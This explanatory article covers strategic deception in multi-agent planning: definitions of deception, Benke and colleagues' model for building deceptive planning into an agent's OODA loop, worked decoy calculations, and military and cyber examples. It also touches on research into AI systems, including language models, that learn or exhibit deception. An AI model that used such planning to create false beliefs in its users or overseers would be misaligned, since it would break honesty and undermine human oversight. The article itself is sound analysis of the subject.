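# Strategic deception in multi-agent planning: how agents plan to create false beliefs and how this is built into their control loops

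## What does it mean for a planning agent to deceive?

Strategic deception in multi-agent planning is an area of artificial intelligence research about agents that plan to create false beliefs in other agents to reach a further goal. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, whether a program, a robot, a simulated fighter pilot or a person. The deceiver is the agent that plans the deception, and the target is the agent whose beliefs the deceiver tries to influence. A target that only watches is an observer. The research borrows from military writing on ruses and from the philosophy of lying. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists route planning, military tactics, defence against cyberattacks and conjuring tricks among the areas where people have tried deception.

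### Planning and the control loop

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions, a goal and usually a cost for each action. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Suppose a delivery robot stands at the gate of a walled yard with a lit lantern. Its goal is to be inside. The yard has a north door and a south door, and the robot can do four things:

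| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the north door | At the gate | At the north door | 4 |
| Walk to the south door | At the gate | At the south door | 6 |
| Go in | At a door with no guard | Inside the yard | 1 |
| Leave the lantern on the south path | At the gate, with the lantern | Light on the south path | 1 |

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, with each action's preconditions satisfied when it is taken. The plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. Walking north and going in has a cost of 5, and the southern route has a cost of 7. A planner that minimizes cost returns the northern plan, which never touches the lantern because doing so would add 1 to the cost without bringing the robot any closer to the yard.

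That plan works only as long as the world stays as the planner described it. Agents in changing surroundings therefore run a control loop in which they take in information, update their beliefs, choose an action, carry it out, and start again. Models of agent reasoning in military simulation are typically variations on this cycle, according to *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (Benke, Papasimeon and Miller, 2021). The standard model comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who set out to describe how fighter pilots make decisions.

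Boyd's OODA loop has four phases, which are observe, orient, decide and act. In the observe phase, the agent gathers data from its senses and prior knowledge, and updates its beliefs about its surroundings and other agents. In the orient phase, it interprets the situation and identifies its options. It then decides on a plan and carries it out, and the results feed into the next round of observation. The loop is more a sketch of decision-making than an algorithm. *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (2018) describes how Grant and Kooter had to fix its treatment of planning and learning to turn it into a general model of military command. The loop extends easily to several agents, each with its own loop, so that one agent can observe what another does in its act phase.

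### Why deception takes two

In a second version of the problem, a guard in the yard can cover one door at a time and goes to whichever door the robot seems to be heading for. Both plans above now fail because the guard reaches the door first and blocks the robot. But the robot can also leave the lantern on the south path and walk north in the dark. The guard sees the light, concludes that the robot is coming from the south, and goes to the south door. The robot gets in at a cost of 6. Leaving the lantern behind, which was pure waste in the first version, is now part of the only plan that works.

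The lantern's listed effects don't include the north door, and the two are connected only through the guard's belief. Deception therefore needs a second agent whose beliefs can be false and guide its actions. A padlock on the north door would have stopped the robot just as well, but it has no beliefs for the lantern to change. The second agent need not be human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that the traditional philosophical definition of deception applies to anything that can have beliefs, possibly including chimpanzees, dogs and infants.

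To find the lantern plan, the robot needs an opponent model, which represents what the guard believes, wants and can do. The model can be very small here, recording only that the guard does not know which door the robot will use, wants to block it, and takes a light as a sign of the robot. The plan fails if the guard does not interpret the light that way.

Many opponent models in this field are models of goal recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal from its actions. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) distinguish between using it to find the agent's actual goal and using it to predict what an observer will think the goal is, which is what a deceiver needs. The observer may be wrong. They take stage magicians as their guide because a magician can rely on one audience after another to draw the same false conclusion, without knowing anything about the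 people in it.

Theory of mind is the broader capacity to represent another agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about oneself. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, describes two accounts of it that come from research on children. In the first, an agent holds a body of knowledge about other people's beliefs and desires, and in the second, it uses its own mind to simulate theirs. The robot could store a rule that guards walk towards lights, or it could run its own planner with the guard's information and goal to predict what the guard will do. The two approaches can also be combined. The reasoning becomes more demanding when the opponent may be deceiving too because, as Klock observes, an agent must then reason about the opponent's beliefs as well as its own.

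### Hiding the true and showing the false

Benke and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both draw on a theory developed outside computing by J. Bowyer Bell, who wrote about insurgencies, and Barton Whaley, who had studied the German surprise attack on the Soviet Union in 1941. In *Cheating and Deception*, Bell and Whaley (1982) defined deception as the "advantageous distortion of perceived reality" and argued that there are only two ways to bring it about. A deceiver can hide the true, which the literature calls dissimulation, or show the false, which it calls simulation.

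The simplest way of hiding is to blend in, which Bell and Whaley call masking. The Soviet navy once sent a noisy submarine from Murmansk to Cuba directly underneath a merchant ship, so that American listening devices would pick up only the merchant ship. A deceiver can also repackage what it wants to hide, as the British did in the First World War when they dressed armed ships as worn-out tramp steamers. When the target already knows that the thing is there, the deceiver can only confuse the target, or "dazzle" it. In 1944 the Germans were certain to notice from the radio traffic that General Patton's Third Army was moving, so American planners sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which existed.

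Showing the false can mean copying something real, inventing something new, or offering a decoy, as when a quarterback looks left and runs right. The best-known invention is probably a fictional British officer from the Second World War. The British gave a dead body his identity and a set of misleading papers, then let it wash up on the Spanish coast so that the papers would reach the Germans.

The robot uses both forms in its plan. It hides its real route in the dark and shows a false one by copying only one feature of itself, its light. Bell and Whaley advise copying no more than the deception needs (a hat on a stick will draw fire as well as a whole soldier). For a planner that is penalized for every action, copying fewer features lowers the total penalty.

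They also hold that showing always involves hiding, but that hiding almost never involves showing. The second claim is doubtful. Masters and colleagues argue that anyone who hides one thing shows another, at least by implication. For example, hiding coins in a jar makes the house appear to have no money in it. In his introduction to the 1991 edition, Bell himself treats hiding and showing as always present. So an agent that only wants to conceal something still has to predict what the target will conclude from what remains visible.

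### Does deception require an intention?

Bell and Whaley's definition of deception includes the chameleon, which changes colour without intending to mislead predators. They call this physical deception and distinguish it from psychological deception, in which a person distorts appearances on purpose. The main dispute over definition is whether the word "deception" fits both kinds, and machines are hard to place in either.

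Many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Someone who announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, may lead a listener to expect C. S. Lewis without meaning to, and this misleads the listener but does not deceive them. Under this definition, an agent can deceive without lying or using words. Kant's example was a man who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief, and a robot could likewise deceive a guard by placing a lantern on a path. The deception must also succeed, so if the guard ignores the light, the robot has only tried to deceive.

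Philosophers disagree about what counts as deception, and some of their disagreements bear on machines. Several also require that the false belief rest on evidence the deceiver has arranged, which would exclude a robot that broke into an electronic guard's memory and overwrote the entry for its own position. Others deny that keeping someone from a true belief is deception, since ignorance differs from error. On that view, much of what Bell and Whaley call hiding would not count as deception. Chisholm and Feehan (1977) took a broader view and allowed even for unintentional deception.

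Sarkadi adapts the intention-based definition for AI. A deceiver intends to make a target believe something that the deceiver believes to be false, with the aim of achieving an ulterior goal. An explicit planner fits this definition well. In the robot's own model it walks north, in its opponent model the guard believes it is walking south, and its plan is meant to bring about both. The definition excludes a robot that gives a false position because its map is out of date, which seems right. It is harder to apply to an agent that has learned misleading behaviour by trial and error and has no representation of anyone's beliefs. IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* notes that intention seems to require theory of mind, yet agents without it can learn to deceive.

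Some AI researchers therefore define deception by behaviour. Park and colleagues, in their survey *AI Deception* (2023), count a system as deceptive when it systematically causes others to form false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The false beliefs need not be the system's goal. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also leaves out intention, because nobody has settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Researchers on animal behaviour face a similar difficulty. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives the widest definition, which covers anything an AI system does that reliably misleads others, including mistakes that come from a wrong model of the world, such as those of the robot with the old map.

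The breadth of Park and colleagues' definition is defensible for a safety standard, since a person who acts on a false position comes to the same harm whatever produced it, but it is much less useful for explaining why a system misled someone. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and a second to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the program will trade and deny it, which looks like deceit, though nothing in the program selects the denial for its effect on anybody. The word "systematically" in Park and colleagues' definition would probably exclude this program, but Shkolnikov objects more generally that the definition works for sorting risks and is too coarse for attributing mechanisms.

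*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward et al., 2023) takes a position in between, requiring intention but defining it by what the agent would choose. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that an agent caused an outcome intentionally if it would have chosen differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose the guard is certain to believe in the southern route whatever the robot does. The robot would then not drop the lantern and would walk straight north for 5 instead of 6. It therefore dropped the lantern to create the false belief, and so created that belief intentionally. Now suppose the robot had dropped the lantern because carrying it drained the battery. The guard would be just as wrong, but guaranteeing the guard's belief would not change the robot's choice, so misleading the guard would be a side effect.

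This seems the most useful definition for planning agents because one can test for deception by starting the planner with the false belief already in place and seeing whether the plan changes. The definition leaves open where the goal came from. A designer gave the robot its goal, and Shkolnikov warns against treating a strategy that somebody supplied as one the machine devised itself.

### Single acts and strategies

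An agent can meet any of these definitions with a single misleading move. According to Benke and colleagues, most computational work before 2021 studied deception on roughly this scale. An agent chose the action or plan that scored highest on some measure of deceptiveness, such as how late in a journey an observer could still mistake the destination, and its success depended on how badly the observer guessed. The deception was the goal. Military deception is mostly strategic, meaning that it extends over time, its parts have to fit together, and it serves an end beyond the false belief. Benke and colleagues, whose examples include the Trojan Horse, want to build this kind of planning into the OODA loop.

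In the legend, the Greeks have besieged Troy for ten years and want their army inside the walls. They cannot open the gates from outside, but the Trojans would open them to bring in a sacred offering if they believed the war was over. So the Greeks build a great wooden horse and hide soldiers in it, burn their camp, and sail the fleet out of sight behind an island. They leave a man behind to explain that the horse is a gift to Athena. At night the soldiers climb out and open the gates to the army, which has sailed back. Bell and Whaley class the horse as invention, a way of showing the false, but the plan depends just as much on hiding the soldiers and the fleet. The order of the steps also matters, because a single ship seen that afternoon would have spoiled the story about the offering.

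If we measure only deceptiveness, the Greeks succeeded as soon as the Trojans believed the horse was a gift, even though the Greeks were still outside the walls. Bell and Whaley note that an enemy can accept an illusion and then react so strangely that the plan fails. For example, the Trojans could have believed the horse was a gift and still left it on the beach.

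## How is deceptive planning built into the OODA loop?

During the Second World War, General Archibald Wavell wanted to attack the Italians in Abyssinia from the north. To draw their troops away, the British led them to expect an attack from the south. The Italians believed it, but they drew back in the south and sent the troops they could spare to reinforce the north. John LeHockey, a US Marine Corps major, quotes the story in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) from Dudley Clarke, who planned the deception. Afterwards, Clarke's team in Cairo made it a rule to ask generals what they wanted the enemy to do, and never what they wanted him to think.

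American joint doctrine on military deception, set out in *JP 3-13.4*, follows the same rule. The objective is to make an adversary take or not take specific actions, and planners must target the decision-maker who can bring those actions about. A planner who follows this doctrine reasons backwards from the goal to the enemy action that would allow it, and then to the belief that would produce that action. Benke and colleagues propose building the same backward reasoning into an artificial agent's OODA loop.

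### The human procedure

Their starting point is a procedure for human planners, which they condense into five steps:

1. Specify the strategic goal of the deception.
2. Specify how the target should react.
3. Decide what to hide or show to get that reaction.
4. Apply the available techniques, such as decoys or camouflage.
5. Monitor the feedback and work out what effect the deception has had.

The planner repeats these steps until it reaches the goal. Benke and colleagues took the steps from several earlier accounts. *Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses* (Almeshekah and Spafford, 2014) is for people who defend computer networks, and its version is based on a more general model by Bell and Whaley. *The Art of Darkness* (Gerwehr, Glenn and colleagues, 2000) covers deception in cities, by and against US forces.

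According to Almeshekah and Spafford, people often neglect the first step, which is to set a goal for the deception. They install a honeypot, a fake machine meant to attract attackers, without deciding whether they want to collect samples of malicious software or watch one patient intruder at work. The two goals call for very different honeypots.

Their example of the second step is a defence against attackers who guess passwords. The system lets the attacker into a fake account, where the defenders can waste its time and study what it is after. The defenders hope the attacker will keep exploring, but it may instead stop and report the working password to whoever controls the attack. The defenders then have to keep the fake account consistent in case somebody comes back to it. If they want another visit soon, they can fake a dropped connection so that the attacker has to log in again.

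In Bell and Whaley's third step, the planner chooses a form of hiding or showing, picks the characteristics it needs, and combines them into a ruse. Bell and Whaley sort ruses by whether the result is meant to go unnoticed or to seem benign, desirable, unappealing or dangerous to the target. The Trojan horse was a desirable ruse, and an armed ship disguised as a freighter was a benign one. This classification is useful to a planner because it links what the target sees to what the target will probably do about it.

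The technique then has to reach the target. LeHockey points out that dummy radio traffic is useless on a network the enemy cannot monitor, and that the enemy should be able to find the same false story in more than one source. For feedback, Almeshekah and Spafford list three signs of success: the target acts at the wrong time or place, wastes its resources, or delays acting. If the target becomes suspicious, the deceiver must either withdraw the deception or strengthen it, often by adding true information to make the story more plausible.

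Almeshekah and Spafford also include two steps that the condensed list lacks. Their planner studies the target's biases before deciding what to show, and assesses the risks before going ahead, including the risk that the target discovers the deception and exploits it. Benke and colleagues reintroduce the biases in the orient phase but give risk no separate step, which weakens their discussion of costs.

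### What each phase passes on

*Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* adds deceptive planning to the deceiver's own OODA loop, in which each phase passes its results to the next. Earlier writers, including Brumley, Kopp and Korb, had connected deception with the OODA loop by treating it as interference with the opponent's loop. LeHockey, for instance, advised planners to make a second move while the enemy was still reacting to the first. In this position paper, Benke and colleagues do not implement the model or test it in an experiment, and they leave the details of each step to later work.

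In the observe phase, the agent combines its sensor data with a briefing on its mission and its opponent. It turns the raw data into symbolic descriptions that a planner can use. For example, it might turn a series of radar positions into "the defender is moving north". It then passes its updated beliefs and current goal to the orient phase, which contains most of the new components.

The Orient step begins with a search for permissive behaviours, which are things the opponent could do that would let the agent reach its goal. The agent finds them by solving a relaxed version of its planning problem, in which it drops the constraint that the opponent is hostile and plans as if the opponent would cooperate. For example, a Greek planner outside Troy would find one plan in which the Trojans open the gates and another in which they surrender. Benke and colleagues suggest using diverse planning,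 which looks for several substantially different plans instead of a single best one, because the agent may have no way of bringing about the first behaviour it finds.

The opponent isn't really cooperative, so the agent next looks for required beliefs, which would lead the opponent to choose a permissive behaviour for its own reasons. Benke and colleagues give no formula for this, but it is easy to write one for an opponent that maximizes expected value. Let b(s) be the probability that the opponent gives to each possible state of the world s, and let u(a, s) be the value to the opponent of taking action a in that state. The opponent chooses the action with the highest value of

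Σ b(s) × u(a, s), summed over all states s.

The required beliefs for a permissive behaviour are then all the sets of probabilities b under which that behaviour ranks highest. To calculate them, the agent has to know what the opponent values, how it chooses and what it can see.

Finally, the agent looks for deceptive affordances it can use to create a required belief. An affordance is an action that something makes possible for a particular agent. Benke and colleagues define a deceptive affordance as a property of an object, agent or environment that permits an action expected to create a false belief in an observer. In their account, these affordances come from the opponent's uncertainties and biases, such as errors in its sensors or limits on its reasoning. They also depend on the deceiver's abilities and intentions. In the example of the robot and the guard, a lantern on the south path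 is useless to a robot that can't put it down, and harmful to one that wants to use the south door.

The effect of a deception also depends on its target. Most earlier research on decoys aimed to fool people. *Towards Causal Models for Adversary Distractions* (Alford and Applebaum, 2021) found that decoys can also slow the decisions of an automated attacker in a computer network, though the size of the effect depends greatly on the type of object. For human targets, Almeshekah and Spafford describe a trade-off between exploiting personal and shared biases. A personal bias gives the deceiver strong influence over one opponent, but it is hard to discover and may not work on anyone else. Biases that all people share work more widely, though an opponent may know about them and be on guard. For example, people tend to find a detailed story more probable than a bare one, so Almeshekah and Spafford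 suggest telling an intruder that the network is down for scheduled maintenance and will be back in three hours, instead of just saying that it is down.

An agent may know its affordances in advance, for example if it carries a radar jammer. Otherwise it has to find them by experiment, and Benke and colleagues leave automating that search as an open problem.

In the decide phase, the agent builds a mission plan from the required beliefs, the affordances and its own ordinary actions. The model's diagram includes "planning landmarks" among the items that pass between phases. In automated planning, a landmark is something that must become true at some point in every successful plan. Benke and colleagues don't explain how they use the term, but a required belief could serve as a landmark for a deceptive plan. For example, the Trojans must believe that the horse is an offering before the soldiers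 can climb out inside the walls.

The deceptions in a plan also have to agree with one another. *Finding Logically Consistent Resource-Deception Plans* (2007) describes a planner that checks for this in computer defence. For a sequence of commands that an attacker might give, it looks for false responses that are consistent with everything the system has already shown the attacker. In a test on the installation of a rootkit, a kind of software that hides an intruder's presence, the planner accepted 72 of 558 possible deceptions. An agent may therefore find many affordances in the orient phase but have few usable plans in the decide phase.

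Once the agent has started to act, it can save effort by continuing with its current plan if it judges that events have not diverged significantly from it. Otherwise it repeats the orient and decide steps with the new information. Benke and colleagues do not specify how much divergence is significant. In a deceptive plan, the agent presumably has to track the target's behaviour as closely as its own progress, since Wavell's troops could have been exactly where his plan put them while the Italians were marching the wrong way.

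Such tracking can be very valuable. In *Deception in Game Theory*, Davis (2016) describes a model in which a mobile missile launcher sends out decoys to lure a patrolling aircraft away from its station. The decoys gave the launcher a significant advantage when the aircraft's past decisions were observable and no advantage otherwise.

These separate steps also help military analysts, who have to explain the behaviour of simulated agents to pilots and other experts who don't write software. If an agent records the reaction it aimed to cause and the belief it tried to create, an analyst can explain why it flew in an apparently pointless direction.

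### A worked example with two corridors

Suppose a raider wants to get into a building through its south corridor. One defender can guard either the north corridor or the south. The raider succeeds with probability 0.9 if the defender is in the north and 0.2 if the defender is in the south. Success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. Without any other information, the defender is equally likely to choose either corridor, so the raider's expected value is

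0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

The raider can also put a decoy in the north corridor at a cost of 0.1. The defender detects the decoy with probability 0.6 and then goes north. If it detects nothing, it picks a corridor at random as before. The defender therefore ends up in the north with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the plan with the decoy is worth

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.76 − 0.1 = 0.66.

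The raider should use the decoy. Each of the numbers has a place in the loop:

| Phase | What the raider does | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Takes in its goal and what it knows about the defender | Success is worth 1; the defender goes to each corridor with probability 0.5 |
| Orient: permissive behaviour | Finds that it needs the defender in the north | Success has probability 0.9 with the defender in the north and 0.2 with it in the south |
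| Orient: required belief | Finds that the defender will go north if it thinks the raider is there | The defender must think north more likely than south, with a probability above 0.5 |
| Orient: deceptive affordance | Finds that the defender can mistake a decoy for a raider | Detection has probability 0.6 |
| Decide | Compares the plans | The decoy costs 0.1; the plans are worth 0.55 and 0.66 |
| Act | Places the decoy and heads south | |
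| Observe again | Sees where the defender goes | The chance of success is now 0.9 or 0.2 |

The threshold of 0.5 in the table assumes that the defender cares equally about both corridors and is equally good at guarding them. The last row shows when the raider might replan. If the defender goes north as planned, the raider can carry on. If the defender goes south, the chance of success drops to 0.2, and the raider has good reason to stop and look for another plan.

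The decoy makes a difference only when the defender detects it and would otherwise have gone south, which happens with probability 0.3. In those cases it raises the chance of success by 0.7, so it raises the overall chance by 0.21. Subtracting the 0.10 penalty for using the decoy leaves a net gain of 0.11. The gain would shrink if the defender were less likely to detect the decoy, and below a detection probability of about 0.29 the decoy would not be worth using.

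These figures assume that the defender infers nothing from silence. A more thoughtful defender might take silence as evidence that the raider is in the south. Suppose it thinks it would detect a real raider in the north with probability 0.6 and could not detect one in the south. After hearing nothing, it puts the probability of north at 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, and guards the south. An honest raider would then meet the defender every time, and its plan would be worth 0.2. The plan with the decoy would be worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.52. The raider would do worse against this defender with either plan, but the decoy would add 0.32 instead of 0.11. The layout and equipment are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the defender reasons, which the raider has to get right in its opponent model.

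### Does the agent need a separate cost-benefit check?

Deception uses resources that the deceiver might need elsewhere. Gerwehr and Glenn (2002), in *Unweaving the Web*, complained that commanders had little analysis to guide such trade-offs, even for a question as simple as whether to use camouflage or decoys. Other researchers have written algorithms that decide when an agent should deceive. Benke and colleagues argue that their model largely removes the need for an explicit check, because deceptive planning takes place in the agent's main control loop. The agent will choose a plan without a deception that uses a lot of resources if such a plan achieves the goal.

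This works for the two plans in the corridor example. If using the decoy reduced the deceptive plan's value by 0.3 instead of 0.1, that plan would be worth 0.46, and a raider that chose the higher-valued plan would leave the decoy behind. But the comparison can lead to a poor choice if the list omits a better plan or the values are wrong.

Suppose the raider could also watch which corridor the defender enters and then take the other one. Watching would subtract 0.2 from the plan's value, twice as much as the decoy does, but the raider would succeed with probability 0.9. The plan would be worth 0.7, which is more than the decoy plan. An agent that built all its plans from required beliefs and deceptive affordances would miss this one, because it doesn't involve a false belief. The search for permissive behaviours might also miss it, because in the relaxed problem the defender cooperates and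 goes north when the raider needs it to, so the raider has no reason to watch. The agent also has to search for honest plans in the original problem, where the opponent is hostile. Benke and colleagues say that the orient phase discovers options for achieving the goal, which leaves room for an honest search, but all three steps they describe are about deception.

The agent also has to account for what it loses if the deception is exposed. In the original example, the worst that can happen to the decoy is that nobody notices it. Suppose instead that the defender recognizes a fraction r of the decoys it detects as fakes, and in those cases concludes that the raider is in the south and goes there. The value of the deceptive plan then falls to 0.66 − 0.42r. If r exceeds about 0.26, the raider would do better without a decoy. A planner that left r out would keep choosing the decoy and expecting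 0.66.

Davis found that few game-theoretic studies of deception treated cost explicitly and that none addressed the risk of the target discovering it, so Davis scored benefit, cost and risk separately for deceptions that change how the target sees a game's payoffs. The benefit is the deceiver's expected payoff with the deception minus its payoff at the equilibrium of the true game, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. If the false belief doesn't change the target's strategy, the deception has no benefit. The cost depends on how far the deceiver has to distort the target's view of the payoffs. The risk is the probability that the outcome reveals the deception, multiplied by what the deceiver would lose if the target then made its best reply.

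Davis tried this on a simulated air duel. Two aircraft have fired missiles at each other, and each pilot can either keep guiding the missile, which makes a hit more likely, or break off and evade. When both pilots see the payoffs correctly, each guides the missile for 10 seconds. In the most effective deceptions, the deceiver persuades the target to break off immediately and then guides its own missile for the full 15 seconds. This adds 0.095 to the deceiver's payoff, which is the average of its chances of hitting the other aircraft and of surviving. If the target discovered the deception and responded as well as it could, the deceiver's payoff would be 0.048 lower than with no deception.

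The search found two versions of this deception. The first had a cost of 3.159, but the target was certain to receive a payoff it didn't expect. The second had a cost of 3.263 and distorted 97 of the 98 payoffs. The exception was the payoff the target would actually receive, so the target would see nothing wrong. A planner that considered only benefit and cost would choose the first version, which was certain to reveal the deception.

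Davis keeps the three scores apart because they may have no common unit. This difficulty doesn't arise in the corridor example, where the cost of a decoy is given in the same units as the success of the raid. If a control loop compares plans by a single number, someone must convert the scores to a common unit beforehand, so the designer does much of the cost-benefit analysis when choosing the numbers to give the agent. Exposure may also do harm that doesn't show up within one mission, such as leading the defender to ignore later decoys.

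A quick check before the agent plans at all may still be useful. Following Wagner and Arkin, Davis holds that a situation calls for deception when each side's result depends heavily on what the other does and their interests conflict. If their interests agree, an honest signal is usually enough. An agent could test for these conditions first and skip the search for required beliefs when it has little to gain from deception. Benke and colleagues are right that the main loop can make the final choice between plans, but this check could save the agent from generating many of them.

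### Where the orient phase can fail

An agent can find a permissive behaviour that no belief would lead its opponent to choose. Suppose the defender's commander will punish it severely for leaving the south corridor, whatever happens in the north. The relaxed problem still has a solution in which the defender goes north, since a cooperative defender would accept the punishment. But the real defender does better by staying in the south in every possible state of the world, and therefore under any probabilities it could assign to those states, so the set of required beliefs is empty. Even if the defender were completely convinced that the raider was in the north, it would stay in the south.

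In less extreme cases, the required belief exists but is hard to create. If a break-in through the south would do ten times as much damage as one through the north, the defender would go north only when it thought a northern raid was more than 10/11 (about 91%) likely. A decoy that made it 80% sure of a northern raid would not change its behaviour, even though its beliefs had changed a great deal.

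The beliefs included in the opponent model also affect whether the set of required beliefs is empty. The raider facing the obedient defender might forge an order from the commander to go north, which would give the defender a false belief about its punishment instead of about the raider's position. Davis gives a similar example using the prisoner's dilemma, where two prisoners each decide whether to confess. Confessing gives a prisoner a shorter sentence whatever the other does, so no belief about the other's choice is a reason to stay silent. The deceiver instead makes the target believe that staying silent while the other confesses will bring slightly less than two years, when the real sentence is three. The target stays silent, and the deceiver confesses and goes free.

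Sometimes the opponent will do what the agent needs without any false belief. Feer's *Thinking About Deception* distinguishes deception from coercion, in which the target has no choice and knowing the other side's intentions makes little or no difference. If the raider could lock the defender in the north corridor, it would have its permissive behaviour without needing to find a required belief.

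Wavell had a different problem, because his planners chose the wrong belief for the Italians to hold. An agent can discover in advance that no belief will work if its opponent model is accurate, but it can't use an inaccurate model to find that model's mistakes. It has to notice that the target now seems to hold the intended belief but still isn't behaving as planned. A more convincing version of the same deception could then make things worse, so the agent should revise its model of what the target wants before it plans again.

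Even when the agent has identified the right required belief, it may have no way to create it. Davis discusses a model of network defence in which an attacker can probe any machine and always learns whether it is real or a honeypot. If probing has no downside and the attacker has plenty of time, it can check every machine before it attacks, so the defender cannot deceive it. If each probe has some downside, the attacker may decide to attack without checking, and the honeypots can work.

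## Where does a false belief enter the opponent's own loop?

The guard in the walled yard also runs a control loop. The misleading signal, a real lantern on the south path, enters in the observe phase, and the guard sees it accurately. The false belief forms only in the orient phase, when the guard interprets the light.

Zager and Zager, in *OODA Loops in Cyberspace*, describe two opponents as a pair of loops that share one environment, so that each side observes what the other has changed. One of their examples is Operation Bolo, from the Vietnam War. North Vietnamese ground controllers knew how raids by American F-105 bombers looked on radar and sounded on the radio, and sent MiG fighters to meet them. The US commander Robin Olds flew fighters along the bombers' routes, using the bombers' call signs and electronics that imitated the bombers. The controllers sent up the MiGs, which suffered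 heavy losses. The controllers' mistake came between observing the aircraft and responding, when they identified them as bombers. Their equipment had detected real aircraft, and sending MiGs was the right response to bombers.

### Four ways to attack a target's information

Around 1999, Andrew Borden, a retired US Air Force colonel, and Carlo Kopp of Monash University in Australia independently sorted attacks on an opponent's information into four strategies. Borden, in *What is Information Warfare?*, lists degrading, corrupting, denying and exploiting. Kopp has subversion in place of exploitation. Brumley, Kopp and Korb (2012), in *Cutting Through the Tangled Web*, match the two lists and hold that all such attacks act on the target's observe or orient phase:

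| Strategy | Kopp's name | What the attacker does | Phase of the target's loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation | Denial of information | Hides information or buries it in noise | Observe |
| Corruption | Deception and mimicry | Passes off a false signal as a genuine one | Enters at observe, causes the error in orient |
| Denial | Disruption and destruction | Disables the target's means of collecting or processing information | Mainly observe |
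| Subversion (Kopp only) | Subversion | Turns the target's own processing against it | Orient |
| Exploitation (Borden only) | None | Listens in on the target's data | None |

Kopp leaves out exploitation because listening in has no immediate effect on how the target functions. Borden doesn't list subversion separately because he follows the Air Force in counting it as denial.

Kopp derived his list from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which gives the greatest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information:

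C = W × log₂(1 + P/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the bandwidth, P is the signal power and N is the noise power. A channel with a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and a signal three times as strong as the noise has a capacity of 2,000 bits per second. If an attacker degrades the channel by tripling the noise, the capacity falls to 1,000. Hiding reduces capacity by pushing P towards zero, and denial does so by pushing W towards zero. Corruption replaces the genuine signal with a false one of the same strength, so the channel still carries 2,000 bits per second and a target that monitors its reception finds nothing wrong. The formula has no term for subversion, which Kopp compares to altering the program that a computer runs.

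The formula fits a radio link well. It is only an analogy for a dummy tank in a field, since nobody has measured the tank's signal power in the relevant sense, but it still helps distinguish two things a deceiver might do. Brumley and colleagues count it as degradation when an attacker blends into the background and the target fails to perceive it, and as corruption when the target perceives the attacker but takes it for something else. This is close to Bell and Whaley's division between hiding the true and showing the false.

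### Inside the orient phase

Boyd listed what goes into orientation, including new information, previous experience and cultural traditions, but did not explain how a person combines them. *The Orientation step of the OODA loop and Information Warfare* (Brumley, Kopp and Korb, 2006) fills this gap by dividing orientation into four sub-steps. In identification, the agent compares what it has observed with what it already knows and asks "What is it?" In interpretation, it asks "What does this imply?" and updates its model of the world. In aims derivation, it asks "What are my aims?" and "Am I achieving them?" In options generation, it asks "What can I do?" and "What will that cause?", then passes its options and their expected outcomes to the decide phase.

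Brumley and colleagues claim that deception causes an error at identification. The target mistakes a false signal for the real thing it imitates, then reasons as if the signal were valid. Their main example is Operation Fortitude, the Allied plan to mislead Germany about where and when the invasion of France would come in 1944. The Allies put dummy aircraft on Scottish airfields to suggest an invasion of Norway. To suggest one at Calais, they invented the First United States Army Group, gave it fake radio traffic, and used captured German spies to report that it was assembling in south-east Britain. After the Normandy landings began, the spies reported that part of this group had gone there as reinforcements, and that a Second United States Army Group was forming for the main invasion.

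| Sub-step | German intelligence before the landings | German intelligence after the landings |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The dummies, radio traffic and spies' reports are signs of real forces | The second army group is a real force |
| Interpretation | The Allies will invade Norway and Calais | The main invasion, at Calais, is still to come |
| Aims derivation | Defend against both invasions | Defend Calais |
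| Options generation | Ways of defending Norway and Calais | Ways of defending Calais, including holding troops back from Normandy |

Each entry below the top row follows reasonably from the one above it. For example, an army group in south-east Britain would have threatened Calais. If Brumley and colleagues are right, a deceiver can leave most of the target's reasoning alone and even rely on it being sound.

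Brumley and colleagues argue that self-deception, which they define as intentionally misinterpreting information to protect a preferred belief, causes an error at interpretation. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that the boosters' seals suffered more damage in cold weather. Managers received the warning and recognized it as one, but they took the damage on earlier flights as evidence of a safety margin. Brumley and colleagues argue that this kind of error can't happen at identification because people have no motive to misread a signal until they have worked out what it implies.

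### Can true signals deceive?

A target can identify everything correctly and still form a false belief, which is a problem for the claim about identification. Suppose a raiding party has ten vehicles. It parks three in plain view near the north corridor and hides the other seven near the south corridor. The defender correctly identifies the three as real vehicles belonging to the raiders and concludes that the attack will come from the north. The error is at interpretation, because the defender has treated the vehicles it can see as a fair sample of those that exist. This isn't self-deception, since the defender has no wish to believe in a northern attack and the raiders arranged the evidence.

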